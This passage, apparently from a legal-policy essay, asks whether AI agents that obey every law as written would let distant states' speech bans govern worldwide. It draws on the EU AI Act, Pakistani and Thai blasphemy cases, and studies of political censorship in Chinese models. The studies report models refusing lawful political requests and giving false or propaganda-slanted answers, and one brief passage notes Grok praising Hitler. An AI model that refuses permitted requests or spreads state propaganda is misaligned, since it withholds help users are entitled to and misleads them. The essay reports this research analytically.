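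Suppose a company earns €50 million a year in the EU after paying to comply with an EU rule, so it stays in that market. Maintaining a second, laxer version for other countries would cost €10 million a year, while selling the compliant version everywhere would lose it €4 million in foreign sales. The company therefore sells the compliant version everywhere. If the second version cost only €2 million, the company would keep both, and the EU rule would affect only the version sold in the EU.

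The cost of a second version depends on how early in development it has to diverge from the first. A different label costs little, but a different training process might require a company to build and maintain two systems.

On this basis, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively predicted a de facto effect for some of the systems the proposal classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, and the European Commission expected compliance to add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing them. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought the effect might extend to foundation models (large general models that companies adapt for many products) if compliance required fundamental changes to the models themselves.

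They did not expect the Act's bans to have much effect on products outside Europe, except perhaps by changing norms. The distant state in the cartoon case is also trying to export a ban. A company can usually switch off a forbidden use in one country and leave it on elsewhere, so even a huge market may not be enough to spread a ban.

### What the AI Act covers in 2026

The Act entered into force in August 2024. It applies to anyone who puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, under Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces. It also applies to foreign providers and deployers "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". For example, a Canadian recruiter that uses an AI system to rank job applicants for a client in Berlin could fall under the Act without an office or server in Europe.

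The output clause, read literally, might cover a web page that an agent publishes in Canada and somebody opens in Paris. But a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's binding text, refers more narrowly to output *intended* for use in the EU. A court would probably take the recital into account, but an agent that read only the article would miss it.

The Act's copyright duty also covers how companies train their models. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright owners' decisions to opt out of data mining. Another recital says this duty applies wherever the model was trained. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Google avoided a similar problem with Google Books by scanning the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defense. The recital is meant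 to close that route for AI companies. But recitals are not binding by themselves, and courts may interpret the duty more narrowly.

If courts follow the recital, the duty could well have a Brussels effect. A company can't easily remove a French newspaper's articles from a trained model for European users only, so it would have to leave them out for everyone or train a second model.

In July 2026 the EU delayed other parts of the Act by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than it had expected. The high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of the systems that Siegmann and Anderljung considered most likely to show a de facto effect therefore don't have to comply with those duties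 yet.

American pressure may also have contributed to the delay. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules, but adds that public sources can't establish how much this mattered. If the pressure did matter, Bradford was too confident when she wrote that foreign governments can do little about the EU's regulatory power.

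The rules for general-purpose models went ahead, and providers of these models have had duties since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding information, evaluating models, restricting them on the market and recalling them, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter. It is too early to know how companies will respond.

### Has the Act changed AI outside Europe?

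There isn't much evidence of a de jure effect so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names only Peru, which has passed two similar laws, and Canada and Brazil, which were drafting them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer of their own. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas it covered, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

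*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) credits the Act with more influence, similar to the GDPR's. These findings are compatible if governments have used the Act's ideas and vocabulary in strategies and guidance without making them compulsory.

Evidence of a de facto effect is also mixed. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act. This is weak evidence against the Act's influence, because a privacy policy is an odd place to mention a law about model safety, and the Commission could not yet enforce the relevant duties.

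Schwab and colleagues report Joel Christoph's argument that companies can divide their compliance by country, because the expensive part, the trained model, stays the same everywhere and only the paperwork changes. A company can then write detailed risk assessments for Europe and publish much less elsewhere. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

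Iradukunda bases the opposing argument on the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they meet the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and customizing a model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code have a reason to follow it everywhere.

Both arguments are plausible because they concern different duties. Companies can easily follow a reporting rule only in Europe, but would find it hard to do the same with a rule about training. Reporting rules may still spread if companies can reuse the reports. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), Christoph recommends a standard format for safety evaluations that regulators in Tokyo or Canberra could also read, since companies would save money by preparing one report for everyone.

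The Digital Omnibus also contains a ban that may spread further than the 2022 forecast suggests. From 2 December 2026 the EU will prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies whose systems could foreseeably be misused this way must take reasonable precautions, and the regulation's examples include cleaning training data and training models to refuse. A company that builds these precautions into a model will probably keep them for all its users. Companies that rely on filters can vary them by country, but few would want to publicize doing so.

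Some companies have responded to EU law by withholding products instead. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal AI models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. Two months later its license for the Llama 3.2 vision models excluded European developers. Apple delayed Apple Intelligence on European iPhones until 2025. Neither company mainly blamed the AI Act. Meta was in a dispute under the GDPR over training on Europeans' posts, and Apple objected to the EU's competition rules for large platforms. But both cases show that companies may withhold products rather than comply, even when they earn a great deal in the EU.

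Lancieri and colleagues predict that neither the EU nor the United States will manage to impose its AI rules on the rest of the world, because other countries have too much at stake to allow it. That may be right for rules about economic and military power, but it seems less likely for a rule like the copyright duty, which could change how companies train models without any other government's agreement.

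### California, New York and the pork case

Bradford built her theory on the California effect. California has a large market and often sets strict consumer and environmental rules, so manufacturers sometimes follow its standards throughout the United States.

California and New York have passed frontier AI laws that mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Schwab and colleagues. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. These duties easily have effects outside the two states, because anyone in the world can read a safety plan that a company publishes for California.

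Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that some state AI laws are unconstitutional. A lab trains a frontier model once, over several months, and can't train a separate one for each state. If New York forces a change in training, it changes the model for people in every other state, who had no vote on the law. Frazier also worries about agents, which might face different disclosure rules as they move from one website to another. He argues that legislators are trying to regulate outside their state, and cites the RAISE Act's sponsor, who said the bill would protect the whole country and the world.

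This argument has to overcome *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the US Supreme Court decided in May 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Almost all of California's pork comes from other states, so the burden fell mainly on farmers there. Pork producers argued that the Constitution forbids state laws that in practice control business outside the state. The Court rejected that rule and upheld the dismissal of their case. States pass many laws that influence behavior elsewhere, and companies that sell in a state normally have to follow its laws.

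After *Ross*, a court is unlikely to strike down an AI law just because developers respond by changing a model for everyone. But Frazier is right that the doctrine remains unsettled, and a law that directly regulated transactions in other states might still fail. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished an older case about an Illinois statute that reached transactions outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. The distant state's ban on satire resembles that statute much more than it resembles California's pork law.

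California also has a stronger claim over frontier AI than over pork, because several leading developers have their headquarters there. Regulating a company where it is based can affect people in other countries. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) advises that American state laws may apply to systems used in the EU when, for example, the provider is based in the state.

Congress can override a US state that goes too far. It considered doing so in 2025, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to CEPA's *The Washington Effect*. Countries have no equivalent legislature above them, so restraining them depends more on the limits that markets impose.

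### Influence without a market

Under the Brussels effect, a company can always leave the EU market. Bradford says that leaving is rarely realistic, but the possibility still limits what the EU can demand. Lancieri and colleagues note that Google and Meta left China, an enormous market, rather than accept some of its government's requirements.

The distant state in the cartoon case has no comparable market. Suppose the company in the earlier example earns 0.1 a year there. It would leave rather than spend 10 on a separate version or lose 4 in foreign sales, and the ban would not affect the Canadian user.

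An agent that obeys every law according to its text never makes this calculation. Of Bradford's conditions, only the strictness of the rule still matters in its original form:

| Condition | Under the Brussels effect | With an agent that obeys every law by its text |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving must cost the company more than complying | The state needs no customers |
| Regulatory capacity | Officials must be able to punish or exclude companies | The agent complies without any threat |
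| Strict standards | The strictest rule prevails if companies sell one version | A ban in one state prevails over permission in the others |
| Inelastic targets | Consumers can't easily move away | Nobody can move outside a law that covers the whole world |
| Non-divisibility | One version must be cheaper than several | The law claims every country, whatever a second version would cost |

Exit also means that lawmakers face consequences for their mistakes. If the EU's rules are too strict, Europeans lose products or pay more for them, and they can complain to politicians who want their votes. The EU delayed its high-risk rules partly because compliance was proving too burdensome. The distant state's ban on satire would do almost no harm to its own residents, since the people who lose the cartoons live elsewhere. The state would have little reason to find out whether the law was bad, or to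 repeal it if it was.

Compliance also means something different for companies than for law-following agents. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticizes Bradford for treating companies' compliance as evidence that European rules deserve to govern the world. That criticism doesn't fit her 2014 article, where she says that her account is only descriptive and that companies often comply reluctantly. Still, a company can comply with a rule without accepting its authority. Apple can sell USB-C phones in Canada without anyone believing that EU law governs Canadian phones. An agent that refuses to publish the Canadian cartoon concedes much more, because it treats the distant state's law as binding in Canada.

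### Would companies build such agents only where markets demand them?

A skeptic could reply that market size still decides which laws agents obey, because companies would design their agents to obey the laws of countries whose customers they want and ignore the rest. If an agent refused to publish a lawful cartoon in Canada, the user would switch to a competitor, and the company would change the agent's behavior.

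This is a strong reply, and it means a company does have a form of exit, since it can redesign the agent. But it will do so only if the refusals lose it more money than the redesign would cost. Losing a few satirists as customers might not justify paying lawyers to sort through the statutes of nearly 200 countries, when an instruction to "comply with applicable laws" takes one line. A second line telling the agent to ignore the laws of states with no connection to the user or the company would also be easy to add, although somebody would have to define "connection".

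Large markets could also help the distant state by accident. Suppose the EU adopted O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal and made law-following a condition of selling agents in Europe, but didn't say which laws it meant. If companies then trained all their agents to follow every law as written, agents around the world would obey the distant state's ban. The EU could prevent this by limiting the requirement to its own law and that of its member states, but it might not, since legislators often leave out territorial limits.

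The skeptic's solution also has a drawback. An agent that follows only commercially important laws obeys for much the same reason as the AI henchman, which considers how breaking the law would hurt its principal. Such an agent would probably let the Canadian user publish the cartoon, but it could also ignore a small country's fraud laws and cheat that country's pensioners.

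## Blasphemy and other speech laws as worldwide vetoes

Nearly every country punishes fraud, so an agent that obeyed a small country's fraud laws would rarely refuse anything that its user's own country allows. Speech laws differ much more, and a sentence that is a crime in one country can be part of the school curriculum in another. The ban in the cartoon case is invented, but dozens of real states have similar laws, and a few have tried to use them against people abroad.

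### Four kinds of speech law

Speech laws of this sort protect different things:

- Blasphemy laws punish insults to God, prophets, scriptures or sacred objects. In Pakistan, insulting the Prophet Muhammad carries the death penalty.
- Religious defamation laws treat a religion's reputation, or its followers' feelings, as something that speech can injure. India punishes deliberate insults meant to outrage religious feelings with up to three years in prison.
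- Laws against insulting the head of state, known in monarchies as lèse-majesté laws, protect a ruler. Thailand's penalty is three to fifteen years in prison for each offense.
- Memory laws control what people may say about history, usually by making it a crime to deny an atrocity. Germany punishes public denial of the Holocaust with up to five years in prison.

Unlike blasphemy laws, laws against incitement aim to protect people from discrimination or violence. The two are often hard to tell apart in practice, because a government can describe almost any blasphemy law as a law against religious hatred.

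Humanists International, an umbrella body for humanist and atheist groups, surveys blasphemy laws every year. The newest edition lists 65 countries where people can go to prison for blasphemy and 12 where they can face a death sentence for blasphemy or apostasy (leaving a religion), according to Humanists UK's *‘Traditional values’ and ‘religious freedom’ used to erode human rights* (2026). Humanists International's *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025) gives the most recent total, from the previous edition, of at least 89 countries with blasphemy laws, home to 57 percent of the world's population. In his preface to the 2024 edition, Andrew Copson breaks this down into seven countries with the death penalty for blasphemy, 63 with prison sentences and 19 with fines or other administrative penalties.

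The total is approximate. Humanists UK's *Most people worldwide live under blasphemy laws* gives 91 countries for the same survey. Humanists International also campaigns to repeal these laws and counts general bans on "hurting religious sentiments", so a narrower definition would give a lower total. Prosecutors no longer use many of these laws, but an agent that obeyed every blasphemy law as written would bring them back into force.

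### Pakistan's notices to foreign websites

On 24 December 2020 the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the country's internet regulator, sent a legal notice to two American citizens, Amjad Mahmood Khan and Harris Zafar. They run a website called True Islam for the Ahmadiyya Muslim Community in the United States. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims and regard their founder, Mirza Ghulam Ahmad, as a prophet subordinate to Muhammad. Pakistan's constitution classifies them as non-Muslims, and its penal code makes it a crime for them to call themselves Muslims.

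The PTA told Khan and Zafar to take the site down, claiming that it broke the blasphemy laws and new cybercrime rules, according to Religion News Service's *Pakistan attempts to prosecute Ahmadi US citizens for digital blasphemy* (2021). Religion Unplugged's *Pakistan Encroaches On International Ahmadi Web Site Content* reports that they faced a fine of 500 million rupees (about $3.1 million) and, according to the site's lawyer, up to ten years in prison. *Pakistan* (2021), a joint statement by the International Commission of Jurists, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, says the notice also warned of a blasphemy charge that could carry the death penalty. Qantara's *Pakistan seeks to block U.S.-based website of minority Ahmadis* reports that Zafar replied that he and Khan live and work in the United States and that the site contains nothing about Pakistan.

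Pakistan's 2016 cybercrime law covers an act committed abroad only if it "affects a person, property, information system or data located in Pakistan". On paper, that makes it narrower than the distant state's ban on satire. It isn't clear how much narrower, since someone in Pakistan who opened the site and took offense could say that it had affected him. This raises the question of who counts as an affected person, as the cartoon did.

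The regulator later wrote that it was banning the site only within Pakistan, and it blocked the site there in January 2021. The News International's *PTA blocks website in Pakistan* quotes the PTA as saying it had acted under laws "applicable in the territory of Pakistan". The Express Tribune's *PTA blocks website over blasphemy charges* adds that, according to the PTA, the site's administrators had not taken up its offer of a hearing. But their lawyer told Religion Unplugged that the PTA never answered her repeated requests to confirm that it wanted only a local block. Khan and Zafar still had reason to worry about visiting Pakistan.

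During 2021 the PTA sent notices to 24 more Ahmadi websites in several countries, and it eventually blocked all of them in Pakistan. Two were Canadian, and they are about the closest real parallel to the cartoon case, since Canadians were publishing religious material that Canada allows and a faraway state objected. Everyone outside Pakistan could still read the sites. If the Canadians had relied on an agent that read the cybercrime act broadly and obeyed it everywhere, the agent might have refused to update them.

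Companies responded to Pakistan's demands in different ways. Google removed an Ahmadi Quran app from its Pakistani app store but left it available elsewhere. It also seems to have removed a search result that named the Ahmadi leader as the caliph of Islam, including for users in the United States, although the evidence for this is a set of screenshots from Khan. Twitter and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, left Ahmadi content up.

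Pakistan can block a website that won't cooperate, but Pakistanis then lose access to the whole site. In February 2023 the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority blocked all of Wikipedia over "sacrilegious content". Officials reversed the decision within days because Pakistanis were losing an encyclopedia over a few pages. An agent that complied automatically would withhold only the forbidden pages, so Pakistan could suppress them without blocking anything, and its people would keep access to the rest.

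In February 2008, Pakistan's main telecom company accidentally blocked YouTube for much of the world for about two hours. It was trying to block the site only inside Pakistan, over a video about Islam, but the false routing instructions it used leaked to networks abroad. Engineers elsewhere treated this as a fault and fixed it. If an AI agent refused to show the same video because Pakistani law applied, its developer might not notice a fault.

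### Thai royal-insult cases against foreigners

Thailand's penal code treats insulting royalty as an offense against the kingdom's security. Thai courts can punish these offenses even when someone commits them abroad, so the law as written covers an American who writes such an insult in America.

Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, translated parts of a banned biography of King Bhumibol and put them online while living in Colorado. Thai police arrested him in May 2011 when he visited Thailand. He pleaded guilty, a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, and the king pardoned him in July 2012. In 2025 the Thai army filed a complaint against Paul Chambers, an American political scientist who taught in Thailand, over a webinar description on the website of a research institute in Singapore. Chambers said he had not written it. Police arrested him in April, prosecutors dropped the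 case in May, and he left the country.

The police arrested both men in Thailand, but an agent that obeyed the text of the law would refuse to post the translation even for an American who never went there.

### The United Nations and "defamation of religions"

Some states have tried to turn their speech laws into an international standard. In 1999 Pakistan, acting for the Organisation of the Islamic Conference (now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, or OIC), proposed a resolution at the UN Commission on Human Rights against the defamation of Islam. Other members objected to singling out one religion, and the commission adopted a text about "defamation of religions" instead. UN bodies passed similar resolutions every year until 2010.

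Supporters argued that hatred of Islam was exposing Muslims to discrimination, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Opponents replied that human rights belong to people, and that a religion has no reputation for a court to protect. A practical objection was that religions contradict each other, so one religion's creed can be a slur on another's, as the Ahmadi case shows. Support for the resolutions fell, and in March 2010 the Human Rights Council, the commission's successor, passed its last such resolution by only 20 votes to 17, with 8 abstentions.

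In March 2011 the OIC dropped the phrase, and the council adopted Resolution 16/18 without a vote. The resolution deals with intolerance and violence against *persons* based on their religion or belief. The only speech it asks states to criminalize is incitement to imminent violence.

Four months later the Human Rights Committee went further. Its independent experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that Pakistan, Thailand and Turkey have all joined. In General Comment 34, its guide to the treaty's protection of free expression, the committee wrote that blasphemy laws are "incompatible with the Covenant", except where they prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. It took the same view of laws that punish opinions about historical facts, and it expressed concern about lèse-majesté laws. General comments carry weight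 with courts and lawyers but don't bind states. Whether an agent could use such standards to decide which laws deserve obedience is a separate question.

The 2011 agreement has since weakened. According to Copson, the OIC brought an emergency resolution in 2023, after people burned Qurans in Sweden, that treated desecrating holy books as a form of religious hatred. In 2024 the council did not renew one of its usual consensus resolutions. Denmark, which had abolished its blasphemy law in 2017, passed a new law against mistreating religious texts in December 2023. Copson isn't neutral, since he was then president of Humanists International, which lobbied against renewing the emergency resolution, but the votes and the Danish law are on the public record.

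States argued for more than ten years about a rule like the distant state's ban, and they reached a much narrower agreement. This history suggests that the ban does not merely enforce a rule that most states accept.

### How Google handled "Innocence of Muslims"

In 2012 a man in California uploaded a crude 14-minute video called "Innocence of Muslims", which mocked the Prophet Muhammad. An Arabic version set off protests in many countries that September, and dozens of people died. The White House asked YouTube to check whether the video broke its rules. Google, which owns YouTube, decided that it didn't and kept the video online.

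However, Google blocked the video in India, Indonesia and several other countries where governments said it was illegal. It also blocked it in Egypt and Libya without any legal demand, because of the violence there. Pakistan, where YouTube had no local version, asked for the video to be removed. When it wasn't, Pakistan blocked all of YouTube from September 2012 until January 2016.

Google applied each country's law only inside that country, a practice known as geoblocking. It also made an exception for public safety that no law required. An agent that treated every blasphemy law as binding everywhere would have had to remove the video immediately, even for viewers in California.

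An American court eventually got the video removed from YouTube worldwide, on copyright grounds. In February 2014, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled for an actress who said that the filmmaker had tricked her into appearing and that she owned the rights to her performance. Google complied, but the full court reversed the decision in May 2015. Dozens of blasphemy laws had not gotten the video removed worldwide because the states that had them mostly lacked the American court's power over Google.

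### Turkey's order against Grok

In July 2025 a court in Ankara ordered a block on some of the output of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. News reports described the order as Turkey's first against an AI tool. The authorities said Grok had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. The Turkish cyber-law scholar Yaman Akdeniz said prosecutors had identified about 50 posts. Insulting the president carries up to four years in prison in Turkey.

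The order covered access from Turkey, so it was limited by territory, as Google's blocks were in 2012. But blocking a chatbot's old posts does little to stop it from writing new ones. A government that wants a lasting result has to get the developer to change the model or its instructions, and such a change can easily affect users in other countries.

xAI changed Grok's instructions for all users that same week, but it would be a mistake to attribute the change to Turkey. Grok had also been praising Hitler in English, which was a much bigger scandal.

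### Chinese-made models and users abroad

China regulates the models directly. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that rules in effect since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and that developers must pass a security assessment before releasing many of these services. The rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so if foreign users run into Chinese speech restrictions, the cause isn't a statute with worldwide reach.

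Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, most of them from 2023. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent, while no American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

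All the models refused less often in English, but Pan and Xu found that language mattered less than the model's country of origin, so an English speaker abroad could run into the same restrictions. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which makes technical weakness a less likely explanation for the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was also the only one of the four that predated the 2023 rules. This suggests the rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM was developed at a university and may have differed for that reason. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

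In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on ten newer models. They wrote 72 requests in which an ordinary person asks for help with a lawful, peaceful political activity, such as a petition about pension reform. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented town, making 216 versions in all, and changed only the place names and the government's name. The table gives the share of English requests that the models refused.

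| Models | Activity in China | Activity in a foreign democracy | Activity in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models (one Chinese, one American) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city. When Liu and colleagues changed the location to Chinese cities, Kimi refused and directed the user to official channels.

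This is weaker evidence of worldwide censorship than it looks. A model that helps with a petition in Toronto but refuses the same one in Wuhan behaves roughly as a territorial law would require, because the activity it refuses would take place in China. The restriction does reach abroad when the user is outside China, such as an exile in London helping friends in Wuhan, but the experiment did not vary the user's location. The Chinese models also refused 24 percent of foreign requests, and some of those refusals may be better evidence of spillover. General caution could explain some of them too, and the American models' results show that a reference to China can make a model more cautious even when its developer is not Chinese.

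Other recent tests suggest that the answers a user abroad gets depend heavily on the language of the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the user when asked the same questions in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about the Tiananmen massacre, but refused to discuss the massacre in Chinese. In a human review of answers in Chinese, 94 percent of Qwen's and 78 percent of DeepSeek's had a propaganda slant. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, which matched about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

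These results are consistent with Pan and Xu's if newer developers have learned to relax the restrictions in English. But language is a poor proxy for location, so a Chinese speaker in Vancouver gets the censored answer, while an English speaker in Shanghai may get the frank one. People who left China are therefore among those abroad most likely to have Chinese speech rules applied to them.

Counting refusals can also understate or overstate censorship. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models often deflected instead of refusing when asked in Chinese, for example by giving heavily qualified help. Such answers made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. But a model may refuse a claim about China because it is cautious about politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) separates this caution from a filter on criticism of China by comparing how often nineteen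 models would help with harmless political claims and with claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. The two rates differed by less than ten percentage points for ten of the models. Claude Opus 5 helped more often with the claims critical of China (83 percent) than with the harmless ones (70 percent), so its refusals can't come from such a filter.

### How a speech rule travels without a statute

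A developer can enforce a speech rule by putting a filter on its own servers to check questions and answers, or by training the model to refuse. The filter affects only people who use that developer's service. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so the refusal is included whenever the weights are copied elsewhere.

Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and run the model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many developers around the world use Alibaba's Qwen models. Suppose a company in Nairobi builds an agent on a Qwen model and runs it on its own machines. Chinese officials have no power over the company, and it never decided to follow Chinese law, but the agent may still refuse to discuss Tiananmen.

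There is some evidence that this happens. *R1dacted*, a study described in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 run without DeepSeek's servers. Just Security also reports that locally hosted Chinese models repeat party positions on Tiananmen and China's territorial claims. Liu and colleagues are more cautious because their experiments could not separate the effects of a model's training from those of filters on the server.

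The rule can also disappear during distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. When researchers asked a distilled model the same question, it replied that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Removing a trained rule takes some skill and motivation, and a company that builds a shopping assistant may have no reason to check what it says about Xinjiang.

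A state can influence models without regulating any developer. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that text from state-controlled media ends up in models' training data and shifts their output. Commercial models gave more favorable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers ran these audits in 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state-coordinated media more often than the older ones did. A model that has memorized a slogan won't necessarily endorse it, so this doesn't show that the bias has grown. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) also found regional differences when 19 models described 3,991 political figures, though ordinary cultural differences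 between developers could produce much of that.

This evidence shows how a restriction meant for one country can end up in products used in others, so it is more relevant to the technical half of premise 4 than to premise 2, that a law applies wherever its text says it does. It doesn't support premise 2, because the Chinese rules aren't written to apply in Nairobi. The distant state in the cartoon case has no AI developer to regulate, so it couldn't spread its restrictions as China can, through domestic developers whose models foreigners want. It would need agents that defer to foreign law.

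### Why speech bans add up to silence

An agent could obey all the world's speech bans at once by refusing to say anything that any of them prohibits, even though no one can obey two conflicting commands. Each new ban would further limit what the agent could say.

In symbols, let S be everything that people might want to say and let B₁, B₂ and so on be the sets of statements that each state forbids. The agent can say only

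S − (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ Bₙ)

which is whatever no state forbids. Adding a state can make this set smaller but never larger.

If an agent obeys every state's speech bans, how much it can still say depends on how much those bans overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 states each ban 1 percent of the things people want to say about religion and politics. If they all ban the same 1 percent, the agent can still say 99 percent. If each state's choice is independent of the others', it can say about 37 percent (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). If no two states ban the same thing, it can say none of it.

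Real bans overlap a good deal, since many blasphemy laws protect the same few religions. But their disagreements are often about the statements that matter most to people. An Ahmadi who says he is a Muslim commits a crime in Pakistan. Another state might treat the claim that he isn't a Muslim as an insult to his religion. An agent that obeyed both states could not say that he is a Muslim or that he isn't.

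Countries' speech laws can conflict, as they do over the killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire during the First World War. Most historians of the subject, and more than 30 countries, call the killings genocide. The Turkish government accepts that many Armenians died but rejects the word. Cyprus made denial of the Armenian genocide a crime in 2015, with up to five years in prison. In Turkey, prosecutors have charged people who affirm the genocide under Article 301 of the penal code, which prohibits insulting the nation and carries up to two years in prison.

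Two Turks were prosecuted for opposing statements they made in 2005 about the killing of Armenians, one in Turkey and the other in Switzerland. The novelist Orhan Pamuk told a Swiss magazine that a million Armenians had been killed in Turkey, and Turkish prosecutors charged him under Article 301. The politician Doğu Perinçek went to Switzerland and called the Armenian genocide an "international lie", and a Swiss court convicted him of racial discrimination. A Turkish court dropped the case against Pamuk in 2006, and in 2015 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated Perinçek's freedom of expression, but neither ruling required either country to change its position on the history.

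Now suppose that a student in Canada asks an agent to write and publish an essay on whether the killings were genocide:

| What the agent publishes | Under Cypriot law | Under Turkish law |
|---|---|---|
| An essay arguing that they were | Lawful | Risk of prosecution |
| An essay arguing that they were not | Up to five years in prison | Lawful |
| Nothing | Lawful | Lawful |

The agent might try to avoid breaking either country's law by reporting that Cyprus takes one view and Turkey the other. This is probably lawful in both countries, but a Cypriot prosecutor might say that presenting denial as a respectable opinion trivializes the genocide, and a Turkish prosecutor might object to a long quotation from the other side. An agent that refused whenever it saw a serious legal risk would not publish the summary. Even if it did, the student would not get the argument they had asked for.

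The agent can obey both states by saying nothing only because their laws prohibit speech. If Cyprus required publishers to acknowledge the genocide, silence would break Cypriot law.

One state's ban is enough to stop the agent from making a statement, so the agent could make it again only after every state with such a ban repealed it. If Turkey stopped prosecuting people who affirm the genocide, the agent still could not write the student's essay if another state, perhaps Azerbaijan, had a similar ban. The student could write and post the essay without an agent, so the worldwide restriction would cover only the part of public debate that people produce with agents.

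### Does the case for speech laws extend abroad?

People who defend these laws have serious reasons. Germany, where the Nazis organized the Holocaust, bans denying it because deniers have often wanted to make hatred of Jews respectable again. Speech from abroad, or hosted by foreign companies, can also endanger a minority. In 2018 UN investigators found that people had used Facebook, an American service, to spread hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar before and during the army's campaign against them.

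A state has the strongest claim to restrict foreign speech in cases like Myanmar's, where the speech urges harm to people inside the state. But most countries prohibit incitement to violence, so an agent that obeys its own user's law would usually refuse to write such posts. It doesn't need to obey the foreign state's ban on satire to protect that state's minorities. Blasphemy laws often work against minorities. Pakistan's notices protected the majority's doctrine from Ahmadis, who can be imprisoned under the same laws.

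The public-order argument is harder to dismiss. The video "Innocence of Muslims" was made in California, and people died in the unrest that followed in Egypt, Pakistan and elsewhere. A local block may not prevent this, because people can riot over a video none of them has seen, so only removing it everywhere would take away the cause. However, a rule that let violent reactions decide what foreigners may publish would reward governments that tolerate or organize riots. Those governments can police their own streets, and they can't reasonably ask a Canadian to stop drawing because they have failed to do so.

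Finally, a democracy is entitled to decide what kind of public debate it wants, and Germans and Americans have chosen differently on Holocaust denial. This is a good argument for letting Germany enforce its law in Germany, but it doesn't support enforcing that law in Canada, where voters have made their own choice.

The democratic argument becomes stronger when a foreigner deliberately joins another country's debate. If the Canadian translated the cartoon into the distant state's language and paid to advertise it there, that state would have a much better reason to apply its law to the advertisements, but not to the copy on his own website.

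## Obeying a law everywhere or only where it was made

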